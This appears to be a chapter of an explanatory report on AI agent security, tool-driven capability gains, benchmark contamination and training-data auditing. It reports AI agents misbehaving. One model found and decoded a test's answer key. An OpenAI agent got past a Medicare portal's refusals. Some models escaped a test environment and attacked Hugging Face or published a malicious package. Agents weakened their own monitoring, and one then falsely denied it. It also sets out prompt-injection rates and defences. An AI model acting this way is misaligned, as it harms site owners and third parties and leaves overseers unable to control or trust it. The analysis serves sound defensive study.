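Most text in these scans came from people with little skill or motivation, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Developers test their models against much stronger attacks and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany the models. The security firm Gray Swan also runs tests. The figures below come from two articles in The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later one), VentureBeat, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

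| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, after 1 and 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
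| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | 2.3% | Fakti.bg |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The same tracker | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The same tracker | 94.3% | Fakti.bg |

The rows come from different tests, so only those from the same tracker can be compared directly. Results within that tracker vary very widely, so the choice of model can matter more than any other precaution. The setting also matters. Opus 4.6 often failed when using a computer but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

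Newer models are getting better at resisting attacks. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, failed 5.5% of the time on the Gray Swan test that was also given to Opus 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and someone may yet devise an attack that the test did not include.

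### Why a small rate still matters

Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying each hostile page it reads. If the chances are independent, the probability that it obeys at least one of 200 such pages is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. By that formula, Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate on one attempt would grow to 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one add little. The formula is therefore a better guide for hostile pages scattered across many tasks than for one attacker who keeps attacking the same task.

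At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent reading 25 million random web pages would encounter about 200 injections, most of them harmless. But a popular service may read that many pages across all its users, and attackers choose where to place their text. For example, someone who wants to influence shopping agents can post in the reviews of a popular product. Even a low average rate is a serious risk if one successful injection can expose a company's email.

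### Making the model and its filters more resistant

One defence is to train models on attacks so that they learn to ignore them. OpenAI trained the agent in its Atlas browser this way in December 2025, after its testers discovered a new class of attack, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI later built GPT-Red, a model that learns to find attacks by practising against other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user supplies the malicious text, but its failure rate on hidden instructions was 3.77%, which suggests that these remain much harder to resist.

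Results like these can make a defence look stronger than it is if the test attacks resemble those used in training. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences. The attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Developers can also put a classifier between the web and the model to look for suspicious text before it enters the context. With Anthropic's added safeguards, the attack success rate after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, but these figures do not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other measures.

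The rarer attacks are, the more harmless pages a classifier blocks for each attack it catches. Suppose it catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages. Among a million pages from a crawl like Khodayari and colleagues', it would catch about eight injections and block 10,000 harmless pages. Developers can reserve a stricter threshold for tasks where the agent could do real damage, but then attacks on less sensitive tasks will get through.

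The agent can also ask the user for approval before it sends a message, spends money or deletes anything. This would have given Comet's user a chance to stop the agent from posting their login code. Approval works less well when a harmful request looks reasonable, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading. Asking also removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alone. It doesn't protect against false answers, because the agent can give one without taking any action that needs approval.

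### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system built on the assumption that a model may obey instructions in a hostile page it reads. CaMeL limits the actions that can follow.

CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no retrieved text, and turns the request into a short program. For a request to email Bob the agenda from a web page, the program fetches the page, extracts the agenda, and sends it to Bob's address from the user's contacts. The second model reads the page and extracts the agenda, but cannot call tools. An instruction on the page could corrupt the extracted agenda, but could not add a step or change the recipient.

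Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a set of rules. If Bob's address had come from the web page instead of the contacts, a rule could block the email or require the user to confirm it. These checks do not depend on either model's judgement, so more persuasive wording on the page cannot defeat them.

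On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are moderate for an agent with access to a bank account, but probably too great for a chatbot that only summarises recipes.

The guarantee depends on rules that somebody must write, and rules that are too loose will allow harmful actions. CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks whose steps depend on what a page contains, such as following an installation guide, because the first model has to plan without seeing the page. It doesn't protect against false information either. If a page falsely describes Ulvexa as safe for children, the second model can extract that claim and the program can deliver it to the parent without breaking any rule.

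OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported. By March 2026 the company was comparing prompt injection to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on employees, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). The comparison is useful because companies do not expect training to stop every employee from falling for a trick, and also require a second signature on large payments.

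The pessimistic view is probably right about models, since testing cannot cover pages that have not been written yet. The argument for CaMeL is stronger when applied to systems, because an agent cannot leak information it does not have or send a message through a tool it lacks. Developers can therefore remove much of the danger by not combining private data, untrusted pages and a way to send messages in one task, but an assistant that answers its user's email needs all three.

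## How tools and search extend what a model can do

Developers can make a language model more capable without changing its weights. A search engine supplies information newer than the training data, and a calculator does exact arithmetic. A model that can run code can write a program to solve a task it would get wrong by answering directly. The software around the model can also give it more time, more attempts or the help of other agents. Someone who has tested only the bare model may therefore misjudge what the whole system can do.

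### Measuring the gain

The simplest measure of what an addition contributes is

gain = score with the tool or scaffold − score without it

where both scores come from the same checkpoint and the same questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a clear example, from a test about figures in biology papers. On its own, Opus 4.6 answered 58.0% of the questions correctly. With a simple tool for cropping images, which let it examine one part of a figure at a time, it reached 78.3%, slightly above the 77% that human experts scored.

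The gain depends on the model as well as the tool. The same tool raised the score of the previous model, Opus 4.5, from 56.6% to 69.4%, a gain of 12.8 points instead of 20.3. The two models are 1.4 points apart without the tool and 8.9 points apart with it, so a tester who compared only the bare models would have concluded that little had changed. (On a test of college-level questions with pictures, the tool added just over three points for both models.)

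Extra attempts can also help, though often less than they would if each attempt were independent. On WebArena, a test of using websites, Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 74.0% at least once in five attempts. Five independent attempts, each with a 68% chance of success, would have completed 99.7%, but, as with repeated prompt injections, some tasks were much harder than others. Extra attempts are useful only if the successful one can be identified, which is easy when code has to pass a test but hard when the output is an essay.

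Some models benefit from working for longer. BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When Anthropic raised the limit on the tokens a model could use from one million to ten million, Claude Opus 4.6 did noticeably better on the hardest questions, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. Anthropic also tested a team of agents, in which one divided up the work and the others searched. The team scored 86.6%, about 2.8 points more than the best single agent, although the two setups had different token limits.

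### How much of a search score comes from searching

A high score on a search test does not show that the model found the answers by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts when it had no search tools. These answers came from its weights, but not necessarily from memorising the test. A model with broad general knowledge can often guess what a question is about.

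The table shows how differently models can gain from the same addition.

| Test and addition | Model | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology figures, image cropping | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Biology figures, image cropping | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% | 20.3 |
| Scientific charts, image cropping | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 3.0 |
| Scientific charts, image cropping | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 77.4% | 8.9 |
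| BrowseComp, search tools | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 |
| BrowseComp, search tools | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 |

MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score about three points apart, but DeepSeek's model gets far more of its score from searching, so it would probably be better for questions about last week's events.

Search can also make a model's answers worse. In one experiment, six models used a search engine from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. Their average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The models often dropped a correct answer in favour of something they had retrieved, whereas a careful person who found nothing useful would fall back on their best guess.

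To reduce the role of prior knowledge, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than they did on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort for the new questions as for those in BrowseComp, so the drop is probably due more to missing knowledge than to harder questions. The test will lose this advantage as newer models train on pages from those 90 days.

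### The same weights at 70% and 100%

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions, which people can solve completely. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a larger gap, scoring 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

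These figures compare whole setups, not single tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses an earlier model to explain how the setups differ. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's service also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context. Because the adapted setup adds both features at once, readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

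The gap also depends on how much reasoning the model does at each step. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one, a gain of about 36 points. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a gain of about 80 points. The adapted setup was also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the runs at the highest setting, because the model could reuse its earlier work.

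OpenAI had already complained that the standard setup put its models at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how two general settings, which keep reasoning and condense old context, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that developers may not use setups built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and their cost.

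ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the standard setup and the adapted one. The standard score is better for comparing models because they all work under the same conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what a paying customer can get. For a safety test, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to use the weaker setup.

In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. The people who set the human baseline did not have these tools. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

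### The argument about non-model gains

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these weaken a common approach to safety. Many company policies and laws focus on the model. Developers test it for dangerous abilities before release and add safeguards based on what they find. This approach works best if a model's abilities depend mainly on its training, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model and they can test it before anyone else uses it.

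The paper calls an improvement that does not come from the base model a non-model gain, and describes three main kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power while the model works. By repeatedly combining its own attempts, a Qwen model with four billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and the system found a previously unknown flaw in real software.
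- **Asset gain** comes from something the developer's testers don't have, such as classified data or restricted equipment. Earlier research found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

Asset gain is especially hard to test because a developer can't measure what a model would do with secret documents it has never seen. However, models that lacked certain knowledge because it was filtered out of their training data could use that knowledge once someone supplied it in the context.

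Pretraining a leading model is extremely expensive, but a scaffold can be cheap to build, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. Thousands of people can look for a better scaffold after a model is released, so some will probably find one that the developer missed. These improvements are harder to anticipate with better models because they can use more complicated scaffolds. Opus 4.6, for example, got more out of the same cropping tool than its predecessor did.

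Goemans and colleagues would keep testing models before release, but they suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for its absolute limit. Developers could repeat tests when a new technique appears and try to forecast how much an existing model will improve. Companies that build unusually capable systems on other developers' models could also test those systems. Cloud providers might look for suspicious patterns of computing use, although privacy law and cost could make this impractical.

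One objection is that the model is still the main constraint. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier, and no scaffold will turn a very weak model into an expert hacker. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if they don't raise the highest level anyone can reach. Critics may also say that many of the proposed measures are premature and would create a confusing mix of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may prove unworkable, but think it is riskier to wait until testing models alone has clearly failed.

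The central claim is convincing, but the paper does not measure how much each source contributed to recent progress. The large ARC-AGI-3 gains came from settings that OpenAI built and could have tested before release, so they are weak evidence that outsiders will discover abilities the developer missed. The gains are better evidence that outside testers can underestimate a model, since ARC Prize had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share some responsibility with its customers under these proposals.

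### When the answer key is on the web

Search creates another problem for testers, because an agent may find leaked answers to the test online. Anthropic blocks known sources of these answers when it tests its models, and has another model review each run's records for signs of cheating. In March 2026, it corrected Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved version of this review found cases that the earlier version had missed.

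The check found three unintended solutions among the 1,266 questions with a single agent (0.24%) and 11 with several agents (0.87%). A team of agents runs more searches, so it has more chances to come across an answer. But the counts are small, and a split at least as uneven as three to 11 would happen by chance about 6% of the time even if the true rates were equal.

The corrections were small. Anthropic marked the three single-agent solutions wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The team still got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had instead marked all 11 wrong, the team's score would have been about 85.9%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.8 to 2.2 points.

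In nine of the 11 cases, the agents found leaked answers. The other two attracted much more attention. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model first spent a long time on ordinary searches, using about 30 million tokens in one case. It then generated reasoning that the question was oddly specific and might come from a test. It worked through a list of known tests, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. It checked the answer with a normal search before submitting it in only one of the two runs.

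In another 16 runs, the model tried the same approach but failed because of technical barriers. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier case in which a model had identified an unnamed test and then solved it this way. It did not classify the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems reasonable for these runs, but it also shows how much a test can depend on unwritten restrictions.

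flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a hostile blog post, objects to the claim that the model "decrypted" the answers. The scrambled answers were public and so was the key, so the scrambling could stop a search engine from displaying the answers but could not keep out anyone who made an effort. The post also points out that real access controls did block some of the attempts.

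This is a good objection to describing the case as a feat of code-breaking, but it doesn't make the test valid. BrowseComp's scores are meaningful only if agents look for the answers to the questions and not for the answer key. The weak scrambling had been enough to protect the key while agents didn't try to decode it. The objection also suggests a straightforward remedy of putting answer keys behind a real login.

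Anthropic also found contamination from some shopping sites that automatically create a permanent page for every search a visitor makes. When agents searched these sites for parts of a BrowseComp question, their queries became public pages that later agents could find. One agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had already worked on the same question. The pages recorded earlier guesses, not necessarily answers, and it is unclear whether they helped later agents. But each new test run can add more pages that the testers cannot delete, so the public web can accumulate an unplanned, lasting record of earlier searches.

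### How much contamination inflates scores

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches and reasoning anyone can inspect. Software checked for web addresses associated with the tests and searched the retrieved pages for the text of each question. A language model then judged whether a page gave away the answer. On one set that people had also checked, this method found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

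The agent retrieved leaked answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams, but to less than 3% of those in MedQA, which comes from US licensing exams. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Pages that revealed only the question, or only the name of the test, did not reliably help.

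The headline finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the gap between the agent's 24.8% score on the full set and its 20.8% score on the 77 questions for which it found no sign of the test online. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard. The agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149 questions, so answers it found directly can account for at most two points.

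MedMCQA gives a firmer estimate because it has many more leaks. Search raised the agent's score from 72% to about 87%, and leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers it to about 85%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from ordinary research, or from leaks that the software could not detect.

Leakage can also be common without changing the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. But it already scored 97% without search, so search raised its score only to 99%. Valyu, another commercial agent, had no leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it searches mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

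Wang and colleagues recommend that testers give every agent the same closed collection of documents, restrict access to test questions and publish full search records. A closed collection prevents leaks and makes results repeatable, but tests that use one don't measure how an agent handles the live web, including pages that contain hostile instructions. Fresh questions like those in LiveBrowseComp avoid part of this trade-off, but someone has to keep writing them.

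### A breach of an Australian health portal

Agents with web access can also affect other people's computers. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Academics use the portal to look up aggregate figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the restrictions without being asked to.

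The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but officials did not disclose what it wrote or exactly how it got in. The agent had also used three other Australian health and crime statistics sites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared entirely normal. He called the impact of the breach "relatively minor".

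The delay caused as much anger as the breach. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its records for misbehaviour by its models. It told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for security reports. The company said it had spent the time in between checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A taskforce is also considering whether anyone broke the law.

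OpenAI had begun its review after a more serious incident. According to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, the company disclosed in July that several of its models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Clearwater (2026), a security company, notes that Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself. Clearwater also reports that Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. A mistake in a test's setup had given three of Anthropic's models internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems while treating them as part of a simulated exercise. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

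These cases call for different precautions. Anthropic's models should not have had internet access, and OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face case escaped an environment meant to contain them. Better isolation could have prevented both. The agent in the Medicare case needed the web for its task, so its developers would have had to restrict what it could do online.

OpenAI has continued to publish such cases. It had disclosed 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count is a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs it reviewed or how many cases it missed. Other developers may have had similar incidents that they didn't look for or didn't report.

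### Limits, approvals and logs

The surest way to prevent an action is to withhold the access it requires. An agent that only needs published statistics could work from stored copies of web pages, so that it sends nothing to a live server. It would miss recent updates and any data that a site provides only on request. A less strict scaffold could let the agent fetch live pages but block requests that write data or go to sites outside an approved list. As in CaMeL, ordinary software, not the model, should enforce these limits.

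An agent allowed only to search and read can still change the websites it visits. BrowseComp searches, for example, have left pages behind.

Human approval can cover cases that fixed limits don't. The Medicare agent's scaffold could have paused when the portal refused a request and asked a person whether to continue. But many sites refuse automated visitors, so an alert after every refusal would become a nuisance. A more practical rule would alert someone when an agent keeps requesting restricted material from a site that has already refused it.

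Logs alone do not prevent harm. OpenAI used its records to reconstruct what happened in June, but it did not find the breach until August. Automatic checks during a run could have shortened that delay. The records also need to be out of the agent's reach. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it.

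Goemans and colleagues also mention unique IDs for agents. If the Medicare agent had sent an ID with each request, the portal's operators could have traced it to OpenAI once they noticed it, without waiting for an email. IDs would help mainly with accidents like this one, since criminals have no reason to use them.

### How tools can make answers easier to check

Taking tools away would also create safety problems. A model without search has to answer from weights that may be months or years out of date, and a model without a calculator can get a sum wrong with no sign of the error. Tools also leave evidence that people can check. Another person can read and rerun a program the model wrote to analyse data, or open a page it cited, but nobody can inspect a fact stored in the weights in the same way.

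The pages an agent cites are more useful for checking its answer than for finding out how the model produced it. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of the agents' search queries came from the models' own reasoning rather than from anything they had retrieved. When a search returned a page that supported the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time. An agent may therefore take an answer from its weights and then look for a page to cite. The citation can still be correct, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact from that page.

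How much people can check also depends on what the developer reveals. Wang and colleagues could follow every step of Tongyi DeepResearch, but for the commercial agents they had only the final answer, a summary and a list of pages visited. Similarly, testers can read all the notes that the model carries forward in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. The adapted setup, which produced the higher score, is harder to inspect because OpenAI's service also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

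## Methods for finding out what a model has learned

An agent's logs can show which pages it read, but no similar record shows what a model learned in training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 95 publications on the problem, notes that a model's weights do not link back to its training data. Auditors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

Researchers can ask what the corpus contains, whether the developer trained on a particular text, which documents caused a particular output, or what kind of model the training produced. These questions are easy to confuse. A page can be in a web crawl but not in the training data, because a filter removed it. A page in the training data can match an answer word for word without having caused it.

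### What is in the corpus?

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to read through for every search, so software builds an index first. The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all the copies of a phrase are listed together. To find them, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes only about 42 steps. A related tool, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a different index to search web-scale text, and its developers used it to look for copied test questions.

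*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used a suffix array to connect a chatbot's replies to its training data. The system works with models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data. It looks for every stretch of a reply that appears word for word in the corpus and isn't part of a longer match. It needs only one search from each starting point in the reply. If the corpus doesn't contain the rest of the reply in full, the search ends between two neighbouring entries in the array, and one of them shares the longest possible opening with the rest of the reply.

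Many of the matches OLMoTrace finds between a reply and the training data are stock phrases, so it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the reply, or 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their words fit the conversation. For the largest model it covers, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training in about 4.5 seconds.

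Finding pages that match a model's output helps users check where a claim or phrase might have come from. For the model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a matching page and judge whether the page was reliable. One of the livelier phrases in a story it wrote in the style of Tolkien also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits.

However, a match between a model's output and a training document is weak evidence that the document caused the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a short biography of Celine Dion, where separate matches cover her date of birth, her birthplace and her Eurovision win. Many web pages give these facts, so the model would probably have produced much the same biography without any one of the matching pages. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the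 output or as support for it. The documents are also not always closely related to the output. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

The search can also miss the true source, because it finds only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that appear in many programs.

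The main obstacle is access to training data. OLMoTrace would work for any model, but only for someone who has all of that model's training data. An outsider can search Common Crawl to see what a developer might have collected, but filtering removes so much that finding a page there is only weak evidence that the developer kept it.

### Was this text used?

An auditor who doesn't have a model's training data can try membership inference, which tests whether the data included a given text. The simplest version uses the model's average loss on the text. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Models usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't, so an unusually low average loss suggests that the model trained on the text.

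A low loss can mean that a text was in the training data, or only that it is easy to predict. A model may do well on an unseen standard software licence because it was trained on hundreds like it. The auditor therefore has to choose a loss threshold for flagging texts and accept some mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a stronger score than a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

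### Why early results were inflated

Early studies reported much better results than membership inference achieves. Many used WikiMIA, a benchmark that takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unused texts from pages about events in 2023 or later. With a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of the training texts. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found 94.7% of them with a classifier that only counted words and never used the language model.

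The benchmark only required telling old pages from new ones, which the classifier could do. Checking the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3% of the training texts. *SoK* (2024) reports that the most useful words for a similar classifier were mostly years.

Das and colleagues found comparable flaws in all eight datasets they examined. One compared research papers from February 2023, which were in the training data, with papers from March, which were not. The two sets were only a month apart, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", the name of a model that OpenAI released in March.

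The same problem affects tests designed for outsiders, who often see a chatbot's words but not its probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test based on how much a model's outputs overlap with the real text. The test reached an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA. The paper acknowledges the difference in dates but notes that few other benchmarks work for models with secret training data.

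### What stronger attacks achieve

Because of these flaws, it was unclear whether membership inference was impossible on large models or researchers had not tried hard enough. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to one billion weights.

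LiRA needs many reference models. The researchers trained 128 of them for each attack, each on a random half of a large pool of web text, so about half the models had trained on any given text. They then checked whether the target model's loss on that text was closer to the losses of the models that had trained on it or those that had not. Because they chose the halves at random, a text's date could not be used to infer whether it was in the training data.

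The attack worked, but not very well. When the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was only 0.55 for the largest. Of the 1,000 texts with the strongest scores for one model, 713 were in its training data, while guessing would have found about 500. Repetition made texts easier to detect, and ten passes over the same data raised one model's AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Developers who repeat their best pages, as those of Olmo 3 did up to seven times, may therefore make those pages easier to detect than others.

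Even the 713 correctly identified texts were practically impossible to extract. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This makes sense because membership inference needs only a slightly lower loss than expected on the text, while extraction needs the model to give a high probability to token after token.

Few auditors can afford to train 128 reference models. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, propose a cheaper test that uses only the target model's probabilities. It adjusts the loss for the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token:

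score = average loss − λ × average entropy

Suppose two texts each have an average loss of 2, but the model's average entropy is 2 on the first and 3 on the second. With λ set to 0.5, as in the paper, their scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The lower score is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text, because the model predicted it better than its uncertainty would suggest. The test also leaves out repeats of a token within the text, since these are easier to predict.

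On MIMIR, a benchmark that takes training texts and non-training texts from the same sources, the new test had an average AUC of 0.60 and found 16.4% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5%. The test beat seven older methods, but most of its success came from computer code. For the largest model, it found 66% of the training texts from the code-sharing site GitHub but an average of about 10% from the other six sources.

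Even the GitHub result may be misleading. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, already gave a rate of 50% on GitHub. Small models usually memorise less, so the two groups of code files may differ in some way unrelated to training.

Membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models, which often see a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from, using only the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the model was trained on the text, fine-tuning will usually have raised the probability of the correct token even at these positions. The score is the total increase in log-probability across them divided by the total decrease.

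For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this method found 66.3% of the training texts with a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The detection rate varied greatly with how the developer fine-tuned the model. The table shows the true positive rates on news articles, again with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | All weights fine-tuned | Small LoRA addition only |
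|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

A hospital that fine-tunes all of a model's weights on private letters could therefore reveal whose letters it used, if others can see the model's probabilities. The result doesn't apply to pretraining, where the corpus is far larger and an auditor has no earlier checkpoint to compare the model with.

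### What a positive result means

Most of a test's positive results can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 texts. If the model was trained on 1% of them, the test flags 20 of the 100 training texts and 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 20 of the 119 positive results, or about 17%, are correct.

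More generally, if π is the share of candidates that the developer used, the chance that a positive result is correct is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

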